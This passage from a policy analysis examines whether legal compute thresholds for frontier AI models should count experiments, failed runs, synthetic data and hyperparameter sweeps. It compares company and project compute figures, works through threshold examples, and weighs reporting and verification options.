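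Automated tuning inside the main run could have a larger effect in California than any of these. If the earlier example were ten times larger, the computing behind the surviving weights would be 4 × 10^25 operations, and all the copies together would take 1.6 × 10^26. The deleted copies were part of the original run in the ordinary sense, so a literal reading of "computing for the original training run" includes them and would make the model a frontier model. If only the computing behind the released weights counts, the model falls below half the threshold.

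## How much does the total change when this work is counted?

Counting experiments and failed runs can raise a model's total by about half, or make it several times larger. The range is wide partly because the figures measure different things. Some are in dollars and cover a whole company for a year, while others are in chip-hours or electricity and cover a single project. Very few are in operations, the unit the laws use.

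### What companies spend outside their final runs

In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, accounted for only 9.6% of that.

The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put actual research spending at $2 billion. This assumption has little effect on the final runs' share, which would be 8% with three years and 12% without any adjustment.

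The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) gives about $390 million, which is most of the roughly $480 million for all the final runs. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost $1.2 billion, nearly a quarter of the $5 billion.

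Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research and development compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The two Chinese developers disclosed this spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They matched each year's spending to the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's training some months before release.

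MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the total.

The other 77% to 90% includes experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released, so the share spent on experiments alone is smaller. Some of this work, such as generating private synthetic data, counts under the EU guidance.

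Counting experiments can change which of two models has the higher compute total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but probably took more to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Newer figures for Anthropic don't separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Either category could include both experiments and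 parts of a final run.

### What single projects record

Two open developers have published records for particular models, and their shares are much smaller.

Hugging Face's training playbook for SmolLM3 lists 276,480 chip-hours for the main pre-training run. Ablations took another 115,200, and the restart and debugging took 46,080. The work outside the main run came to 58% of the main run's chip-hours, or 42% counting only the ablations.

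In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity use, carbon emissions and water use from developing and training the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. They found that development had about half the impact of the final training runs.

| Developer or model | What the figures cover | Unit | Final runs' share | Other work for each unit of final run |
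|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole company, 2024 | Dollars | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | Whole company, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Dollars | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | Whole company, late 2024 to late 2025 | Dollars | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| SmolLM3 | One model | Chip-hours | 63% | 0.6 |
| OLMo | One series of models | Environmental impact | About 67% | About 0.5 |

The gap between the company and project figures probably arises partly because a company's total includes research for products that may come out years later or never, while a project's records cover only work done for that project. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute may also have needed fewer experiments because they could build on a large body of published research. Denain and Wu expected a similar effect among companies, with those behind the frontier needing fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's share fits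 this expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell.

For a developer near a threshold, the project figures are closer to what a law could plausibly count, because they concern identifiable models. But those models took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and nobody has published comparable records for a frontier model.

### Dollars, chip-hours and operations

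None of these shares is a share of operations. To get from dollars to FLOP, one has to know the price of a chip-hour, the chip's peak speed, and its utilisation:

FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. On these assumptions, $1 million buys between 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP (at $3 and 15% utilisation) and 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP (at $1.50 and 35%), a more than fourfold difference. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts.

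Chip-hours avoid the problem of price but not the other problems. Many chips run faster when they use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so a developer can do the same number of operations in fewer hours. Under the definition in California and New York, an 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one.

Utilisation is also lower in experiments than in a final run. Engineers tune a final run to keep every chip busy for weeks, but during experiments chips sit idle between runs, when jobs fail, and while staff debug. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a final run and $1 million on experiments, at $2 per chip-hour, with utilisation of 35% in the final run and 15% in the experiments. The final run then takes 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the experiments take 2.7 × 10^23, so experiments account for half of the spending but only 30% of the operations.

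The same correction would raise the final runs' share at OpenAI. If its other work performed half as many operations per dollar, final runs would make up about 18% of the operations instead of 9.6%. They would reach half only if the other work performed about a ninth as many per dollar, which seems unlikely for a company that pays billions for its chips. So most of OpenAI's research and development operations in 2024 were probably outside the final runs, but the dollar figures can't show exactly what share.

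*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts experiments in floating-point operations (FLOP). It covers 36 techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The total for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the ablations. Training Llama 3 405B took about a million times as much. Nine of the 36 techniques needed hardly any operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training whole models. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

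This is compatible with the company figures because Barnett added up only the experiments that researchers published, mostly successful ones. The totals leave out failed ideas, early exploration, and much of the later work needed to check that a technique still helps in a large model. Much of OpenAI's spending presumably went to such work. Many of the 36 techniques also came from outside the company that used them, so that company's development compute would not include the experiments behind them, even if a law counted all of it. DeepSeek, for example, developed only 5 of the 17 techniques that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3.

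However, the experiments are growing quickly. Among techniques that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used in the original papers grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Barnett calculates that if this growth continued to 2028, the median would be 10^24 FLOP. Ten such projects would together reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Dividing a company's total among its models

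A threshold applies to each model separately, so a company's total compute is of little use without a rule for dividing it among models. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI shows how much a model's count could depend on that rule.

GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models in the estimate, took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 3 × 10^24. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion that year on compute outside its final runs. This spending could be divided among the models in proportion to the cost of each model's final run, which would add $9.40 for every dollar spent on training GPT-4o mini. If the other work got half as many operations per dollar as the final run, the model's total would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

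Another way is to divide the $4.5 billion equally among GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video model Sora Turbo, and the o-series of reasoning models, which gives $900 million for each. At $2 per chip-hour and 15% utilisation, that comes to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put GPT-4o mini above the EU, California and New York thresholds. So the same small model could count as 3 × 10^24, 1.8 × 10^25 or 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on which counting rule applied.

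The gap between a company's total spending and the cost of a single model has grown since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably went to serving customers. A total this large is very weak evidence about whether any particular model crossed a threshold.

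### A worked example near the threshold

An invented project can show what each kind of work does to the total. A company trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. (Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. The active ones are those they use, and only these belong in the usual formula.) Pre-training takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

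Post-training took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth as much as pre-training, and generating private synthetic data took 0.5 × 10^25. An earlier attempt at the pre-training run, which the company stopped at 20% and discarded, used 1.44 × 10^25. Rollbacks in the second attempt wasted 0.22 × 10^25. Sweeps, ablations and other experiments took 6 × 10^25, or 69% of the compute for the final pre-training run and post-training combined. That is somewhat above the share for SmolLM3 and far below the company-wide ratios.

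| What the total includes | Added at this step | Total | Total for a project one tenth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run with post-training | | 8.7 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Plus private synthetic data | 0.5 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Plus failed work | 1.66 × 10^25 | 1.09 × 10^26 | 1.09 × 10^25 |
| Plus experiments | 6 × 10^25 | 1.69 × 10^26 | 1.69 × 10^25 |

The full-size model stays below the American threshold of 10^26 in the first two rows and crosses it in the last two. On the narrow reading of the state laws, only the first row counts, perhaps with the rollbacks added, which would bring the total to 8.9 × 10^25. Either way, the company would not have to treat the model as a frontier model. The final run is only 1.3 × 10^25 short of the threshold, so counting either the first attempt or the experiments would push the total over it, but counting synthetic data and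 rollbacks together would not.

Even if the law counted only 22% of the experiments' compute, adding it to the final run would be enough to reach the 10^26 threshold. The first attempt and the final run together barely reach it, and would have stayed just below it if the company had stopped the attempt at 18% instead of 20%.

The smaller project can be compared with the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same way. Under the Commission's guidance, the second row is probably the right total, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts and the other additions probably don't. The provider would then estimate 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and have no duty to notify.

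The Commission tolerates a 30% error in compute estimates. Adding synthetic data raises the first total by 6%, and adding failed work raises the second by 18%, so an estimate could omit either one and stay within that margin. Adding experiments raises the third total by 55%. Two providers could therefore report figures too far apart for the margin to cover just because one counted experiments and the other didn't.

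In the EU, the amount of synthetic data could matter more than any of the disputed work. Epoch AI reports that generating the data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training it. At that ratio, the smaller project would have used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP on synthetic data instead of 0.5 × 10^24. That would raise its total under the guidance to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold even with no experiments or failed runs counted. Phi-4 is an extreme case, since Microsoft trained it on an unusually large share of synthetic text.

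The size of the final run needed to reach the American threshold depends heavily on the assumed ratio of other compute to final-run compute. If experiments and other work added 58%, as for SmolLM3, a final run of 6.3 × 10^25 operations would be enough. With OpenAI's company-wide ratio, even after halving it to account for lower utilisation, a final run of about 1.8 × 10^25 would be enough.

### How many models would a wider count bring in?

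*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) allows a rough answer by forecasting how many models will exceed each threshold. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, so about 84 would fall between the two thresholds.

In their model, each tenfold range of model sizes gets about ten times as much compute as the range below it, so each range contains roughly the same number of models. Spreading the 84 models evenly on a logarithmic scale is therefore reasonable. If a law counted experiments and these added 50% to every total, a model with a final run of 6.7 × 10^25 would reach 10^26. About 15 of the 84 models would then reach that threshold, in addition to the 81 already above it. If experiments doubled every total, about 25 would.

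The effect looks smaller when measured in time. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models. At that rate, a model of a given rank would cross the threshold about three months earlier if every total rose by 50%, and five or six months earlier if every total doubled. People who see the threshold as a crude filter might accept that shift, but it matters more to a company with only one model near the threshold.

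These forecasts can't show how large the experimental share is. Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training released models, and 60% to everything else, including experiments and serving users. They took this split from an earlier analysis rather than measuring it. Their forecasts also assume that the largest runs keep growing, and recent statements from Anthropic give some reason to doubt that the best models will need runs as large as the trend implies.

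### What published totals include

Developers have long published figures that leave out experiments. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and ablations, but many people quoted it as the cost of building the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The excluded work would have had to use about twice that much compute to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP.

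A compute total labelled "cumulative" may still leave out experiments. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) gives a cumulative 39.3 million chip-hours, which is the sum for three released models, the largest of which took 30.84 million. The card has no entry for ablations or test models. Outside estimates also tend to be narrow. Epoch AI's database counts pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation, so its figure for a model can be lower than the total under the EU guidance.

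The most important recent figure is Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases "considerably less" (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These models include some that set new performance records. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use pre-training loss to set common limits.

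The figure appears to include pre-training and post-training but exclude experiments. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, confirmed on social media that the figure covers reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the article, describes the figure as the total for a single training run. It also reports that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

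This makes Anthropic's figure most like the first row of the invented project. It is less clear whether the figure includes private synthetic data, discarded attempts, or the training of an earlier model whose weights the company reused. That earlier training could be large. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training rather than the product of a new pre-training run. If so, both state laws and the EU guidance would add the earlier model's compute to the later one's.

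The choice of rule probably matters little for whether Anthropic is a frontier developer in California, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and Nesov thinks that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than that. The rule matters more for models below that threshold, because California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model that a developer deploys. If experiments counted, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model if its share of them took more than 3 × 10^25. That is 43% of its own training compute, close to the proportion for SmolLM3's ablations. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would need a share more than four times its own training compute. OpenAI's ratio is higher than that even when halved to allow for lower utilisation, so whether such a model qualified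 would depend on how the company divided its experiments among its models.

More developers could end up in this position. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that as research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Much of that productivity comes from experiments, so the final run would stay below the threshold partly because of work that the narrow reading leaves out. According to the same report, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would then be frontier models whether or not their experiments counted.

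## Should the law count this work?

The case for leaving experiments and failed runs out of a model's total has four premises:

1. A compute threshold stands in for a model's capabilities, which nobody can test before the model exists.
2. When a developer discards a set of weights, nothing in them reaches the released model.
3. What the staff learn from experiments helps many models, much as published research does.
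4. Any method of assigning experiments to particular models would be arbitrary and costly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, from May 2024, relies on the second of these arguments. It recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". The Forum was set up in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which a wider count would affect. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Heim and Koessler recommended the Forum's method in 2024, and Erben and colleagues later followed many of its practices, including this exclusion. Heim is an author of both works, so they are not independent endorsements.

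Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would instead count all the compute a developer uses on a project. That includes operations that the mathematics did not strictly require, such as multiplications by zero, and work done well before training, such as curating data or training a teacher model. It also includes versions that the developer trained but dropped after comparing them with the one it kept. They argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers keep regulators from seeing much of their work. This side has its own interests too, since Schreier was at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funded Casper and Bailey.

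### Does a narrow count miss efficiency?

Scaling laws describe a model's performance as a function of its pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler therefore saw no empirical basis for counting even fine-tuning. No comparable curve relates a company's experiments to what one of its models can do, so a total that included ablations would be hard to interpret.

But a scaling law holds only for a given training recipe, and developers experiment to find better ones. If a company's experiments halve the compute needed for a given level of performance, its run of 6 × 10^25 operations produces a model as capable as one trained with the older recipe using 1.2 × 10^26. Under a narrow count, only the model trained with the older recipe exceeds the American threshold.

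Such gains are a large part of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of it to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research compute contributes:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling compute while labour stays the same would speed up progress by about 37%, though the model's exponents are rough. Tadepalli also uses the model to argue for limiting a company's overall research compute, which is different from adding that compute to a particular AI model's total.

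The narrow count does miss something, but adding the experiments' operations would correct it poorly, because the compute an experiment uses is a bad guide to its value. In Barnett's figures, the experiments behind FlashAttention, a faster way to run one part of a transformer, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, some 15 times as much as the experiments behind the transformer itself. A failed ablation would also add as much to the total as a successful one of the same size.

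A regulator could get most of the effect of counting experiments by lowering the threshold instead. If experiments added 50% to every model's total, counting them at a threshold of 10^26 would cover the same models as ignoring them at 6.7 × 10^25. Counting them would give the regulator new information only where developers differ in how much they experiment. Those differences partly reflect how much each company can learn from its rivals' papers.

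Pre-training loss would measure efficiency more directly, since it falls when a training recipe improves, however much compute the experiments used. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Reinforcement learning does not affect pre-training loss, so a loss threshold would miss improvements made at that stage.

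### Do discarded runs leave anything behind?

Casper and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and keep the one that performs best. The discarded runs still contribute statistically to the result. Suppose a company trains ten branches from one checkpoint, and their test scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best branch will score about 1.5 points above the mean. The company discards the other nine branches' weights, but if it had trained only one branch, it would have had no reason to expect the extra 1.5 points.

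Someone who supports exclusion can reply that the released weights would be just as capable if the company had trained only that branch and been lucky. Choosing the best of ten branches also improves the model only a little for the compute it uses. Counting all ten would treat the model as though it had received ten times as much training after the checkpoint, which would normally improve it much more than that choice did.

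The comparison with published research is harder to defend, because companies keep many of their findings to themselves. Casper and colleagues propose a clearer rule, which would count what a developer makes or buys but exempt open resources it gets free from others. The compute behind those resources is often impossible to trace, and anyone can use them. To stop a company from publishing a half-trained model just to exempt its compute, they suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the new project began.

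This rule separates private work from public work, but it makes the total a worse measure of a model's capability. Suppose two companies train identical models with the same learning rate. The first found the rate in its own sweep and published it, and the second took it from the paper. Only the first company's total would include the sweep, although a regulator would have the same reasons to worry about both models.

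### One sweep, three models

Suppose a company runs a sweep of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and uses the results to train three models. Excluding the sweep, their totals are 9.75 × 10^24, 9.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule for the sweep | Model A | Model B | Model C | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 9.75 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | None |
| Equal shares | 1.005 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | A |
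| Counted in full for each | 1.065 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^24 | A and B |

With equal shares, the three totals add up to the compute the company used, but A's total depends on how many other models use the sweep. If the company trains a fourth model with the same settings, however small, each share falls from 3 × 10^23 to 2.25 × 10^23 FLOP. A's total drops to 9.975 × 10^24, back below the threshold, although nothing about A has changed. Dividing the sweep in proportion to each model's own training compute would stop a tiny model from pushing A below the threshold, but a large one trained later could still do so. In the EU the company would also have to estimate A's total before training, when it may not know what else it will build.

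If the sweep counts in full toward each model, A's total does not depend on B and C, but the three totals add up to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP more than the company used. This double counting matters little, because regulators compare each model's total with the threshold separately. The European Commission's rule on pre-existing weights already counts shared compute this way when two models start from the same weights.

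The greater difficulty with counting in full is deciding where to stop. The sweep for A may have built on one from the year before, which built on earlier ones, so a company could end up adding its whole research history to every new model, including small ones that pose little risk. A law would need a cut-off, such as counting only experiments from the 12 months before training, but developers could then schedule their work around it.

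If none of the sweep counts, each model's total depends only on that model's own training and the data and weights that went into it. I think this is a large practical advantage, because the rule has to give a definite answer for each model.

### Relabelling

Casper and colleagues worry that a narrow count invites "creative compliance", in which developers move work into whatever category the law leaves out. Their example is DeepSeek's cost figure of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 learned some of its abilities. They argue that if a law accepted such figures, developers would have more reason to shift costs and compute into exempt activities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also recommends closing loopholes instead of giving up on thresholds, which regulators use mainly because they make potentially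 dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

But the DeepSeek example is about a teacher model, and relabelling works much better for teachers than for experiments. According to Epoch AI and its co-writers at Google DeepMind, an early student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and was trained with only 3% of the teacher's compute. A learning-rate sweep gives the final training run only one number, the learning rate. A company that moved a tenth of its pre-training compute to sweeps would therefore release weights with a tenth less training.

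The risk of relabelling is a good reason to count teacher models and generated data, but a much weaker reason to count sweeps and ablations. Automated search during the main run is an exception, because most of the operations can go into copies of the model that software later deletes. A legislature could count every copy trained during the run without counting the small experiments before it.

Developers could also exploit the boundary of a full count. They would no longer have a reason to describe training as an experiment, but they would have a reason to describe experiments as basic research. Casper and colleagues concede that basic research is a grey area, and they do not decide whether it counts when a developer later uses the resulting technique in a model. They expect some ambiguity under any standard because a company's projects are never completely separate. They would rely on itemised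 reports to hold developers to account for their choices.

That concession matters because some companies spend several times as much outside the final runs as on them, and much of that spending may go to research that serves no particular model. The disputed part of a full count could therefore be larger than the rest. It could grow further as AI agents run more experiments that nobody planned for a specific model.

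### Would counting discourage safety experiments?

If all of this compute counted, a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to cancel experiments, including those meant to make its models safer. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt activities that only reduce risks to society and do not make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that others can audit.

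Many activities are harder to classify as safety or capability work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques for this reason, and because each exemption would make the compute total less consistent. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may present capability research as safety work, which is called "safetywashing".

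Safety work probably uses a modest amount of compute. Suppose a law assigned 5 × 10^24 FLOP of research compute to a model, and safety work made up 6% of it, as in Anthropic's estimate for July 2026. The safety work would come to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting it would change the outcome only for models within 3% of the EU threshold. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so a small share of compute need not mean little effort. Even so, a company within 3% of a threshold would watch its total closely, and it could cancel a safety experiment more easily than a pre-training run.

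Under a narrow count, safety experiments need no exemption because no experiments count. Safety training that changes the released weights still does.

Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds pressure developers to prefer methods that use less compute, which could discourage research that is compute-intensive now but valuable later. Counting experiments toward the threshold would extend that pressure from the choice of training method to the research itself.

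### What could an outsider check?

A regulator can check a narrow count by comparing two estimates, one based on the model's parameters and training tokens and the other on chips and running time. But no formula gives the number of ablations a company ran.

Hardware logs record everything the chips did, but not what the work was for. Erben and colleagues also note that when several processes share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much each one uses it. Logs are therefore better for checking a company's total compute than for dividing it among models.

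Cloud records have a similar limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate how much compute each customer uses, and notes that this total is an upper bound on the compute used for any single job. The bound can sometimes show that a customer stayed below a legal threshold. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 chips for a year, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. The chips perform about 6.3 × 10^25 operations, so the customer cannot have reached a threshold of 10^26 that year even if every experiment counted. With 20,000 chips the total is 2.5 × 10^26, which could have trained one model above the threshold or ten models that were each below it.

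To tell those apart, the cloud company would have to classify the jobs. That is easier for a narrow count, because a single run on thousands of tightly connected chips for months has a recognisable pattern. Working out which of a thousand small jobs had helped which model would be much harder. Erben and colleagues add that a determined developer could split its work among several cloud companies, that some developers and cloud companies are closely linked or even the same firm, and that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

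Itemised reports could record the purpose of each piece of work, which logs and cloud records don't show. They need not be expensive to produce, since researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that many large companies already track compute by project, although there was no generally accepted standard for this tracking. But the reports would depend on the developer's own descriptions, so an auditor would have to compare a sample of them with the code and the logs.

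The public would probably see little of the detail. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. A list of experiments and their results would be sensitive for the same reason.

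Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, a check that needs no access. Under a narrow count, it would flag honest developers with excellent training recipes as well as dishonest ones. That might still be useful, since supporters of a wider count worry about highly efficient models below the threshold.

### Reporting experiments without counting them

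Most of the difficulties above come from assigning experiments to particular models. A law could avoid this by requiring companies to report their experiments without adding them to any model's total.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. A company would log each job's chip-hours, the person responsible, the time, the type of chip, and the code and data. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that does not. Experiments on algorithms, data generation, filtering and training would all go into the first group, so nobody would need to decide which model an ablation had served. The company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the split.

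This proposal is meant to let companies prove that they have slowed capability research, not to classify models. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, such research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They concede that companies would have strong reasons to cheat during a slowdown and that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify one, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's own figures are a much simpler disclosure of the same kind.

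Someone would still have to decide what counts as capability research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They say the simplest robust definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, but would consider dropping its exemption for narrow safety work if disputes over it proved too difficult. Mistakes would matter less here than in a model's total, because a misclassified ablation would slightly change a published percentage rather than decide whether a law applied.

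Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. Only large frontier developers have to publish those, so a company that stayed below 10^26 on a narrow count would not have to publish one. To reach the companies that matter most for this debate, a reporting duty would need a trigger that does not depend on the size of a single model.

### A threshold for the developer

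Total spending could be such a trigger. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could bring a project under the law, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data, which takes no compute, or generate it with a model, which costs less but takes a lot of compute. These thresholds apply to projects, however, so someone would still have to decide which experiments belong to which project. New York's original RAISE Act did have a test for a developer's combined spending, but it counted only the cost of final runs.

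A test based on all of a company's research and development compute would include experiments automatically. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, OpenAI would have been well above it in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai would have been far below. The test would therefore miss companies that build capable models cheaply by following the leaders. Legislators would also have to update the threshold as chips became cheaper, and to separate research spending from the cost of serving customers. You's estimate for Anthropic, for example, covers compute and infrastructure for the whole business.

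A law could go further and place most of its duties on the developer rather than on individual models. Casper and colleagues mention this option, and also regulating "model families", as ways to handle models that differ only by a little fine-tuning. Epoch AI and its co-writers suggest placing duties on the developer because it would avoid arguments over how to define each kind of compute. Neither group works out the details.

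California and New York already tie their heaviest duties to a company's revenue, but a model's compute total still decides whether the law applies at all. A legislature could also apply the law to any company that spent enough on research. That company would have to publish a safety framework, protect its whistleblowers and report on its experiments, even if all its models stayed below 10^26.

Some duties, such as testing before release, would still apply to particular models, and a narrow count could be used to decide which ones. The threshold could be lower for companies that the law already covered, because they would already have the staff and procedures. This arrangement would cover a company whose efficiency came from years of experiments, without anyone having to trace those experiments to a model. The existing threshold would have to remain for smaller companies, because otherwise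 a company with modest spending could train a very large model and have no duties.

The main drawback of a developer-level test is that a company could come under the law by spending heavily on research that never produced a dangerous model. That seems acceptable for duties such as reporting and whistleblower protection, but harder to justify for expensive ones. In the EU, such a test would also require an amendment to the AI Act, because Article 51 classifies models rather than developers. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without an amendment.
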